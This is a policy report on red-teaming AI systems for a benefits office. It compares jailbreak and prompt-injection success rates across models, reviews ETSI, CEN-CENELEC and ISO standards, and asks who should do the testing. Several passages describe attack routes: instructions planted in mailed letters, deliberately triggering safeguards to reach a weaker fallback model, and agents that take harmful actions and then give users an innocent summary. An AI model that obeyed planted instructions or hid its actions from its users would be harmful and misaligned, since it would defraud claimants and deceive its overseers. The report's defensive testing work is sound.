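Testers learn more when they can switch safeguards off one at a time. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one without the outer classifiers and one with all safeguards. When asked for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while the version with all safeguards refused every time. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, and little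 would have stopped an attacker who got past the classifiers. SecureBio reported the problem within days of getting access, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in that test even with the classifiers off.

In June 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure comes from retesting a known attack, so it is weak evidence that the model would resist a modified one.

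People may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened at all. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. If that is correct, the researcher got the model to discuss a forbidden subject but obtained nothing dangerous, and testers would disagree about whether that counts as a successful jailbreak.

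### Is resistance to planted instructions improving?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published more detail than its competitors. Its system cards (reports published with new models) give success rates for different numbers of attempts and kinds of agent. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, and an August report on Opus 5 by the Japanese site TechFeed.

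| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10; 63% with 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 | TechFeed |

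Only the last two rows are directly comparable. They show a clear improvement, with the attack success rate after 15 attempts falling by nearly two thirds from one model to the next. The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with three outside organizations, Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come to score too well for the results to be useful.

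Opus 4.5's rate was 4.7% for a single attempt on the benchmark but 0.5% in the public competition, probably because the benchmark contains only strong attacks while the competition also counted every participant's failed attempts. Because the tests differ in this way, the table as a whole should not be read as a fall from 63% to 2%.

The improvement also appears in Anthropic's tests with attacks that adapt to the model, which allow 200 attempts in each scenario. Against programming agents, these attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 0.41% with Fable 5, according to an analysis of the system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). This is better evidence than the benchmark, whose attacks are fixed. But what happened with Claude Code in August suggests that automated attackers still miss things that a determined person finds.

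How well an agent resists attacks depends a lot on its task. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer by looking at the screen, a single attempt succeeded about one time in six. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and still 57.1% with them. If the benefits office's case-management software is so old that the assistant has to operate it through the screen, a good score in the programming test would not show that the assistant can resist attacks there.

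Web browsing used to be a weak point too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, based on Anthropic's own system card, that none of the attacks in 129 scenarios worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent. With so few scenarios, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be above 2%, so "solved" is too strong. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

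OpenAI publishes less detail by kind of agent, but its reports cover the main attacks separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks that develop over several messages, and prompt injection. Separate sections let a buyer see which attacks a company has tested, though a rate is still hard to use without the number of attempts.

Google's newest models have the thinnest public record of the three. The security company PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark consists of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, with attacks modelled on those that PromptArmor has found in the real world. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in promoting the benchmark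 as unique. If its claim is true, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood every other known benchmark but failed on a new one.

Resistance to planted instructions has improved a great deal in a year and a half, at least in the best models and against the attacks that developers measure. It is much less certain that resistance has improved against a skilled person who studies one product for a month, because few such attempts become public, and those that do are usually successful.

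### Weaknesses in whole products

Microsoft has tested more complete products than anyone else who has published on the subject at length. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from its AI red team, report more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of these products were models alone, but many were assistants and other applications connected to data and tools.

In tests of current systems, simple methods have often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks tended to combine several weaknesses. In one operation, which required no access to the model's weights, the testers used a series of hand-written prompt injections to learn about the system's internal functions, get it to run them, and obtain users' private data.

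Microsoft tested 100 of its own products, chose which cases to describe and set out its conclusions as eight lessons. Its account shows what kinds of flaws the team kept finding, but not how many of the products had a serious one, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The lessons also predate most of the agents now in use, though the advice to attack the whole system is still sound.

A safeguard can add a weak part to a product. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with stricter safeguards in the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most robust model so far on the outside benchmark for planted instructions. But when the safeguards flag a request, another model takes over. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful attack in the company's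 own tests ran on this fallback model. The main model's score therefore did not cover the whole product, and an attacker who knows this has a reason to trigger the safeguards on purpose. An office should ask its supplier which models might process its letters, and have them all tested.

According to paddo, the same safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to hacking. A developer could reduce this loss by making the safeguards less sensitive, which is one reason a later version of a product may be less resistant to attack than an earlier one.

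### Cameras, classifiers and military systems

For AI that isn't a language model, researchers have published many attacks on experimental models and far fewer tests of systems in use. Such AI includes the payslip model at the benefits office, face recognition, and software that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs.

Nasr and colleagues recall that other researchers regularly broke image classifier defences published at leading conferences, usually with variations on known attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only to the kinds of alteration those attacks used.

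Simple, cheap software breaks image classifiers more reliably than any person could, because it can calculate which way to change each pixel. With language models, experts still find attacks that software misses. A team should therefore spend much of its budget on computing when it tests the payslip model, and more of it on people when it tests the assistant.

Microsoft's team tested a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with an illegal activity, but it often complied when the request appeared as writing in a picture. Its developers had apparently given less attention to safety training for images than for text. An assistant that reads scanned letters directly, without first converting them to text, could have the same weakness, so testers should submit their letters both as text and as images.

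None of the competitions or developers' figures described here covers a military recognition system. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such results secret, and the American memorandum on AI in national security does not provide for publishing them. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence about military systems than about chatbots, and cannot assume that these systems resist attack as well as the best language models now do or fail as often as experimental classifiers. An enemy may have to paint a real vehicle in a way that works in changing light and at different distances, which is harder than altering a file. But an enemy state can also spend years on the problem and may capture the equipment.

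### From simulated agents to a live office

None of these studies involved attacks on a government office's live service, so how their findings apply to the benefits office depends on what would be different there.

A live office is in some ways harder to attack than the simulated agents were. The fraud ring can't watch the assistant's conversation or see at once why a letter failed. It has to guess the names of tools and the format of case files, whereas participants in the second competition knew which action to aim for. The office can also have protections that the simulated agents lacked, such as a telephone call before a bank account is changed or a rule that limits the assistant to the sender's own file. Even if one letter in 35 succeeds against the model, such protections may prevent any damage.

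Other differences between the tests and real use favour the attacker. The second competition allowed only a single turn, whereas the ring can spend months sending letters that build on earlier ones. It can also practise on the same model elsewhere, since attacks that work in one setting often work in another. The office may also lack the improvements made in 2026 if its supplier built the assistant on a cheaper or older model two years ago and has not replaced it.

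Even the lowest published attack success rates are a concern for a service that must accept letters from anyone. If each of the ring's letters were as strong as an attack in the newer Gray Swan benchmark, and independently had the same 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, the ring would have an even chance of at least one success after about 350 letters. The independence assumption is doubtful, and most fraudsters write weaker attacks than the benchmark's. But the office handles thousands of letters a week, and an extra 350 spread over a few months would hardly stand out.

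The kinds of failure found in these tests are more likely to apply to other systems than the percentages are. Testers have repeatedly shown that an agent can take a harmful action on a stranger's instructions and then give its user an innocent summary. An office whose assistant handles letters, tools and summaries in the same way should assume that this can happen to it until its own tests suggest otherwise. Dziemian and colleagues have released the software behind their competition, along with 95 attacks that worked on one of Alibaba's open models, and the office's testers could adapt both for use on a copy of the assistant.

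## Which standards exist, and what do they ask of a test?

An office that adapts published attacks for its own tests still has to decide how many letters to send, how much time to give the testers and what result is good enough. It can consult technical standards, which are documents in which experts agree how to do something. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI's standard, the main European one on AI security so far, requires a test before a system goes into use but doesn't specify any of these three things. Most of the standards that would cover testing in more detail are still drafts.

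AI security standards define terms, set security requirements, describe how to run a test, or help an auditor decide whether to issue a certificate. A buyer needs to know which of these a standard does, because a supplier certified for good management may never have attacked its own model.

The buyer should also check whether the standard is finished. In July 2026 the main international committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Its European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35. The prefix "pr" on a European standard's number means the standard is still a draft.

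### Definitions and the ATLAS catalogue

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines general AI terms. The NIST taxonomy is more useful for naming attacks, but other documents define some of the same terms differently, which affects what a test result means.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. A letter with planted instructions fits this definition. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282. Their draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that makes the system behave very differently. A doctored payslip fits this definition, but the letter does not, and the draft covers it separately as indirect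 prompt injection. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its product withstood adversarial examples even if nobody had tested it with planted instructions.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from gathering information to causing harm. Each technique has an identifier, and the catalogue includes case studies.

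Testers can use ATLAS to plan an attack from start to finish. The fraud ring, for example, might study the office's replies, practise on the same model elsewhere, plant an instruction in a letter, get the assistant to edit another claimant's file, and collect the payment. Each stage is something to test and a point where the office could stop the attack. In their report, testers can label each finding with the technique's identifier, so that other offices can look the technique up. They can also list the techniques they did not try.

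ATLAS helps testers decide which techniques to try, but not how much effort to put into each. A team that sent one planted letter and a team that spent three weeks revising its letters could both list indirect prompt injection as tested. A long list of techniques can therefore make a test look more thorough than it was.

### Security requirements: the British code and ETSI's standard

In January 2025 the British government issued the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code for developers and operators of AI systems. It covers systems from design to disposal, except those that academics build only for research. After consulting on the code, the government took it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard.

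ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The British government planned to update its code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under EN 304 223, developers shall make sure that every model or system they release has been security tested. Operators shall test a system with the developer's support before they deploy it. Both shall re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the benefits office could not rely on the supplier's score alone.

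The standard only recommends independent testers, new tests after a major update, and sharing the developer's findings with operators. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's guide to the British code, puts the test and the independent testers in a single instruction, so readers can think both are equally binding.

The testing provisions also have a gap that matters to the benefits office. They recommend that developers check whether a model's outputs give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". The fraud ring is neither an operator nor an end-user, because it only mails letters. Elsewhere, the standard requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks in general, and its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection. But a tester who followed only the testing provisions could overlook attacks through mailed letters,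 the office's most exposed route.

### Security requirements still in development

NIST is writing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts security measures from a general catalogue, here NIST's SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's *AI Research* page still described them as in development in August 2026. The overlay for single agents would suit the benefits office's assistant best.

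SP 800-53 already includes penetration testing, with red-team exercises as an optional addition. It leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which systems to test and how often. The overlays could fill in those blanks for AI or advise organisations on how to do so. More detail is needed, since NIST acknowledges that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively address evasion, model extraction and several other attacks.

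ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026, although they had already adapted its definition of data poisoning. It will recommend measures without requiring them, so a supplier's statement that it "follows ISO 27090" will reveal little about what the supplier tested.

### Test methods

The published ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part is about formal methods, which prove that a model has a certain property instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. According to Genorma's standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, this part covers how to select, apply and manage these methods.

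The earlier payslip model, with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, illustrates such a proof. Suppose a forgery scores −0.3, below the passing score of zero, and the tester wants to prove that no change of up to 0.02 per input would make it pass. Such changes can raise the score by at most 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2, to −0.1. The model would still flag the forgery, so the tester has ruled out every change of that size without trying any of them. If the forger can change each input by 0.05, the score can rise by 0.5, to 0.2, and the proof fails.

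Real networks have many layers, and software has to calculate the range of possible results through all of them. This can be slow, and the range can come out too wide to prove anything. Somebody also has to choose how large a change to allow. The method is useful for the payslip model but, like randomised smoothing, is of little use for an assistant that reads free text.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI should be more relevant to the assistant, since one planned part deals with red teaming. Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development in July 2026. Until the red-teaming part is final, a supplier cannot properly claim to have tested its product to that standard.

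OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, offers practical instructions for testers. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, from January 2025, covers the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. The *AI Testing Guide*, from November 2025, divides tests among the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data, and gives the aim, sample attacks and possible fixes for each test. One of these tests covers indirect prompt injection.

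OWASP's sample attacks would help the benefits office's testers get started, but like any published set, they could not replace letters written for this assistant. OWASP also publishes several "top ten" lists of AI risks, which help testers choose tests but do not explain how to run them.

### Certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those auditors. A certificate shows that the organisation has procedures for assessing risks and checking its systems, but not that any particular system resisted an attack. The benefits office should therefore still ask its supplier for test results.

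A certificate for EN 304 223 would be closer to what the office needs. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system meets the standard.

Certificates also go out of date quickly because suppliers keep changing their models. In announcing another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. TS 104 008 instead describes automated, continuous assessment. The benefits office could use this approach to rerun old attacks between full tests.

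### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attack but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards, and CEN and CENELEC write them. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

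From then on, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the Act's requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a limit that the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show in another way that their systems comply.

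On 23 July 2026, BSI, the British standards body, announced EN 18286, a new quality management standard, and said it provided a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). The Commission did not announce the standard's listing until 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). Companies could therefore buy the standard nearly three months before they could rely on the presumption.

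EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including its procedures for testing. A provider that follows it can be presumed to have a proper quality management system, but not an AI system that resists attack. ETSI's EN 304 223 deals with attacks, but it is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

prEN 18282 is the standard meant to provide a presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. CEN and CENELEC opened it to comments on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If the Commission then takes about as long to list it as it did with EN 18286, the listing would come in April 2027. Providers of systems for benefits decisions would then have about eight months to use the standard before the Act's high-risk rules apply to them.

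The draft standard prEN 18282 covers poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Its chapter on testing has clauses on when to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming and acceptance criteria. Conventional cybersecurity is outside its scope, so providers are instructed to use it alongside ordinary security standards. Part of the EchoLeak attack, for example, went through a gap in an ordinary link filter, and a provider could miss a gap like that even after following the draft carefully.

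The titles of the planned standards no longer make clear which one will cover robustness. In December 2025 the Spanish authorities expected prEN 18229-2 to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed the same number under the title "Transparency". DIN, the German standards body, still uses the old title in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry but describes a document about transparency. DIN also lists a new Part 4 on accuracy, begun on 4 August 2026, so the committee seems to have split up the work.

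### Speed, consensus and access

To meet the demand for AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to shorten their procedure. If the comment round on a draft goes well, they can publish it without a formal vote. They would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts.

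According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The warning is reasonable for security tests. If the shortened procedure applies to prEN 18282 and a reviewer finds that a test is too easy, the first version could still be published with that test in it. Providers who used the test could then be presumed to comply with the Act once the Commission listed the standard. The Commission's review is supposed to catch such problems, but its staff would have to recognise a weak test. Delay would also cause problems, because without a standard each provider has to decide alone what Article 15 requires.

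Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN charges from €149.80 for the draft prEN 18282, and the free sample gives only the titles of the testing clauses. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Spain's interim guides

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guides to help companies prepare before the harmonised standards are ready. The guides on cybersecurity and robustness, dated 10 December 2025, were developed through a pilot project in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. They are not binding. AESIA planned to revise them once EU lawmakers had adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which they did in July.

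One example in AESIA's cybersecurity guide (2025) is an automatic system for awarding benefits. The provider, a start-up, first lists its assets, such as the model and ten years of anonymised decisions on benefits. It then lists everyone who works with them, including the sales staff, and records who has access to what. AESIA also tells providers to use such lists to build a threat model that covers each asset's weaknesses and the people responsible for it.

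The guide tells providers to use automated security tests throughout development and to apply the same protections to updates. In its second example, a fictional company whose system records employees' attendance runs these tests on every new release and whenever it adds training data. It also holds an internal review every three months and an external audit every year, but real providers set their own intervals.

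AESIA recommends looking for poisoning with STRIP, a method in which testers distort inputs and measure how much the model's answers vary. A model's answers to an ordinary image usually change when testers blend other images into it. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, the model tends to keep giving the answer the attacker chose, so unusually steady answers are suspicious. STRIP suits the payslip model better than the assistant, which writes free text.

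AESIA's robustness guide mostly covers failures that happen without an attacker, but one of its examples is also relevant to attacks. In it, a police force uses AI to detect false crime reports, and the provider tests whether small changes to a report's wording change the verdict, because a single word could cause the system to dismiss a true report. The test could reveal weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, but it covers only small variations on existing reports and doesn't search for the wording most likely to fool the system.

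### The evidence the benefits office would need

Suppose the benefits office decides to follow both ETSI's standard and AESIA's cybersecurity guide. It would need roughly the following evidence.

| Subject | ETSI EN 304 223 | AESIA's cybersecurity guide |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A threat analysis, updated when settings change | A threat model based on lists of assets, weaknesses and people with access |
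| Permissions | A risk assessment showing that the assistant has only the permissions it needs | A record of each person's role and access |
| Tests before launch | Results of a security test, preferably by independent testers, and of repeated evaluations of the supplier's model | Results of automated security tests throughout development |
| Human checks | Evidence that the technical measures supporting human oversight work | Records of staff training in AI security |
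| After launch | Logs, and tested plans for incidents and recovery | Security indicators, and audits at set intervals |

ETSI's rule on permissions may help the office more than ETSI's rules on testing, because following the permissions rule would mean giving the assistant's account access only to the sender's own file.

The rule on human oversight is also useful. If the office relies on caseworkers to catch altered bank details, it has to verify the technical measures that support those caseworkers. The exercise with incomplete summaries, described earlier, would provide some of the evidence it needs.

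The rules on testing are much easier to satisfy. The office could test the assistant once with each of ten letters containing planted instructions, see none succeed, and file a report. That result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%. An auditor might object that so small a test is poor evidence that the assistant can withstand attacks, but ETSI's standard sets no minimum number of letters.

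Following AESIA's guide would give the office a better record of what it has and who can access it. The guide's requirement for automated tests would probably also lead to more trials, but the office could meet that requirement with a fixed set of known attacks and no adaptive ones.

### Pass marks, attacker budgets and numbers of trials

ETSI's standard sets no pass mark, no attacker budget and no required number of trials. The other documents mostly leave these choices to their users or are unfinished.

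| Document | Latest status | Who decides how hard to test and what counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Issued January 2025; voluntary | The developer and operator |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | The developer and operator |
| NIST control overlays | In development, August 2026 | The agency, under the existing SP 800-53 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft, May 2026 | Not final |
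| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published | The user, who chooses what to prove |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development, July 2026 | Not final |
| OWASP testing guides | Published 2025 | The tester |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | Not final; the draft has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| AESIA's guides | Published December 2025; revision planned | The provider |

The introduction to prEN 18282, a draft standard from CEN and CENELEC, argues that security techniques for AI are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. A provider that cannot reasonably use a certain technique may therefore choose another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also acknowledges that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack.

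Systems also differ in how much harm a successful attack can do. A 1% attack success rate might be acceptable for a chatbot that gives out opening hours, but not for an assistant that can redirect payments. A single limit for both would be too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the assistant.

Fixed tests also go out of date. EN 304 223 refers to the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months before ETSI adopted the standard. An old reference does little harm, but any model whose developer had trained it on an old set of attacks would score well on them. China's rule that a model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions has this weakness. A supplier can also meet almost any limit on the attacks' success rate if it can choose weak attacks.

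A provider that sets its own pass mark has a reason to choose an easy one. The AI Act requires providers to define test thresholds in advance, but it lets them choose the numbers. Article 13 also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. Without a common measure, one provider might report the result of a test with ten letters and another the result of a month's work by experts. A buyer could hardly compare the two, and an authority would struggle to prove that a test was inadequate.

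The arguments for flexibility are convincing against a universal limit on the success rate of attacks, but much weaker against a minimum amount of testing effort. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has long rated attacks by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment they require, and a product has to withstand attackers up to a chosen level. An AI standard could similarly require several weeks of adaptive attacks by testers with a stated level of skill, plus a few hundred trials for each serious attack goal. Running the trials on a copy of the system would cost little, because software can send the letters and check the files. Paying experts for several weeks would be a burden for a small office, so the required effort should depend on the harm an attack could do.

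A strict pass mark still makes sense for harm that ordinary software can prevent. If even one planted letter changes another claimant's file, the restriction on the assistant's account has failed and the office should repair it. The office can't hold the assistant's summaries to that standard, because no known defence stops every misleading one. It has to choose a tolerable rate of misleading summaries, based partly on how quickly its staff would notice a mistake.

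## Who should do the testing, and what can governments do themselves?

Testers who would prefer not to find a flaw can meet a required minimum of effort with weak attacks, so it matters who they are. The tester could be the model's developer, the agency that uses the system, a paid outside firm, or a state body, but each lacks something that a good test needs. It is probably best for developers and state bodies to test the models that many agencies share, and for each agency to have outsiders test its own system. State bodies already do some of the testing of shared models, but governments did not set them up to test individual agencies' systems.

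### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights and safeguards, but not the office's settings | Strong on models | Weak, because it sells the model | Can keep findings to itself unless a law or contract says otherwise | The developer, and eventually its customers |
| Agency that uses the system | Its own permissions, documents and staff, but seldom the weights | Usually weak on AI | Mixed: it wants a safe system but has already bought this one | Can protect case files | The agency |
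| Outside firm | Whatever the client grants | Strong but scarce | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | Bound by contract, but knows several clients' flaws | The client |
| State body | Whatever developers agree to, unless a law gives it more | Strong in a few countries | Has no model to sell, but may have other interests | Can use classified information, and may classify the results | Taxpayers |

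The developer has the best access to the model, can fix the flaws it finds, and employs many of the people who know how to find them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. But a developer that publishes a serious flaw may lose sales, and its customers can rarely tell what it left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that it is hard to verify that promised safeguards exist because the technology is complex, changes quickly and is often proprietary.

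The developer can't test the benefits office's own settings, so the office has to. In July 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency recommended regular red teaming and adversarial testing in its advice on AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Yet few benefits offices employ anyone who can design an adaptive attack. The manager who bought the assistant may also not want to hear that it fails, so that manager should not choose the testers or be the only person who reads their report.

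Leaving all the testing to the agencies would also waste a lot of work. If a hundred offices each paid two testers for three weeks, they would use 600 weeks of skilled labour, much of it finding the same weaknesses in the same model. If a developer or state body had already attacked the model and shared what worked, each office's testers could start from those attacks and concentrate on the parts that differ between offices.

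Outside firms have the skill to test AI models and don't sell models of their own, but they depend on clients who can take their business elsewhere if they dislike the results. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, runs test environments in which AI models attempt hacking exercises. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular tests models for clients including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This weakness in the arrangement is not evidence that Irregular has softened a finding. Financial auditors have the same problem because the companies they audit pay them. An agency could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the testing firm itself, under a contract that lets the firm report serious flaws directly to a public authority.

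A state body is most useful for testing systems against attackers that a private firm can't imitate. Two consultants working for three weeks can imitate a fraud ring, but not a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that such a service may put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into a top-priority operation lasting several years. Government teams can't match those resources in an exercise either, but they know how such operations work.

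### The state testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most public record of testing safeguards. The government founded it in 2023 and staffed it partly with people from OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, but as a trusted testing partner it can have a developer's misuse filters switched off, which no ordinary customer can.

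CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of NIST and ran the agent-hijacking tests described earlier. It can publish its methods, so it is more useful to a benefits office than a body whose work is classified. Jake Taylor, who established the centre, argued in August that the ability to verify AI systems must keep pace with their power (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect national security systems and defence companies. Most of the NSA's public work on resistance is guidance. In May 2026, for instance, the NSA, CISA and agencies from four other countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends managing the risks of agents within an organisation's existing security arrangements. The NSA may also test systems in secret, but a civilian office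 can't learn much from those tests without access to the results.

France took a cheaper approach. Its institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, was created in early 2025 and is not a separate legal entity. It links bodies that already had relevant staff, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. This connects experts in attacks with experts in measurement. But each body still has its own work to do, so INESIA's capacity depends on how much time they can spare.

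Several of these institutes work together in a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 on whether agents leak sensitive information in different languages. Joint tests help show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. They also let institutes share the work of testing in languages that a single institute may not cover.

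These bodies all concentrate on models, methods or general advice. An office can use what they publish, but it needs someone else to send the test letters.

### Can governments check what developers tell them?

American national security practitioners doubt that their government can do this testing itself, according to a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in September. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, including current and former officials, military officers, and academic and technical experts. Of respondents, 87% had worked or still worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government service.

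The headline of Geller (2026), *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, is slightly stronger than the wording of the survey it reports. The survey's foreword describes agreement that the government lacks "dedicated, independent capacity to test, evaluate, validate, and verify" AI systems, but it does not give a percentage. CAISI has tested models by itself and found serious weaknesses, so the government can check some claims. On this account, it does not have enough people to do so routinely without relying on the companies.

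The respondents also thought this capacity was worth having. Asked which measures would best reduce catastrophic AI risks, 74% rated model testing and evaluation four or five on a five-point scale, the highest share for any measure. Geller adds that they worried the government's heavy dependence on industry expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which an authority serves the industry it oversees. A tester who needs a developer to explain how its model works, and may hope for a job there later, is in a weak position to contradict that developer.

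The survey measures opinion and does not count testers or examine their work. The respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the project. But the respondents would know from experience whether an agency had anyone to call for testing. President Trump signed the national security memorandum on AI, which demands standard test methods, in the middle of the survey period, and this might have made later answers more hopeful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Earlier disclosure might have made answers less hopeful.

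On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks that is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported a day later that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is strange because CISA already helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators with their security, and a task force without it has to rebuild those relationships or do without them. The benefits office would most need CISA's help after a test, when somebody has to warn every other office that uses the same model.

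### What France learned from a crisis exercise

ANSSI held a crisis exercise on attacks against AI systems on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people discuss an unfolding crisis rather than attack a real system. It could therefore reveal confusion about who does what, but not how well any AI system resists attack.

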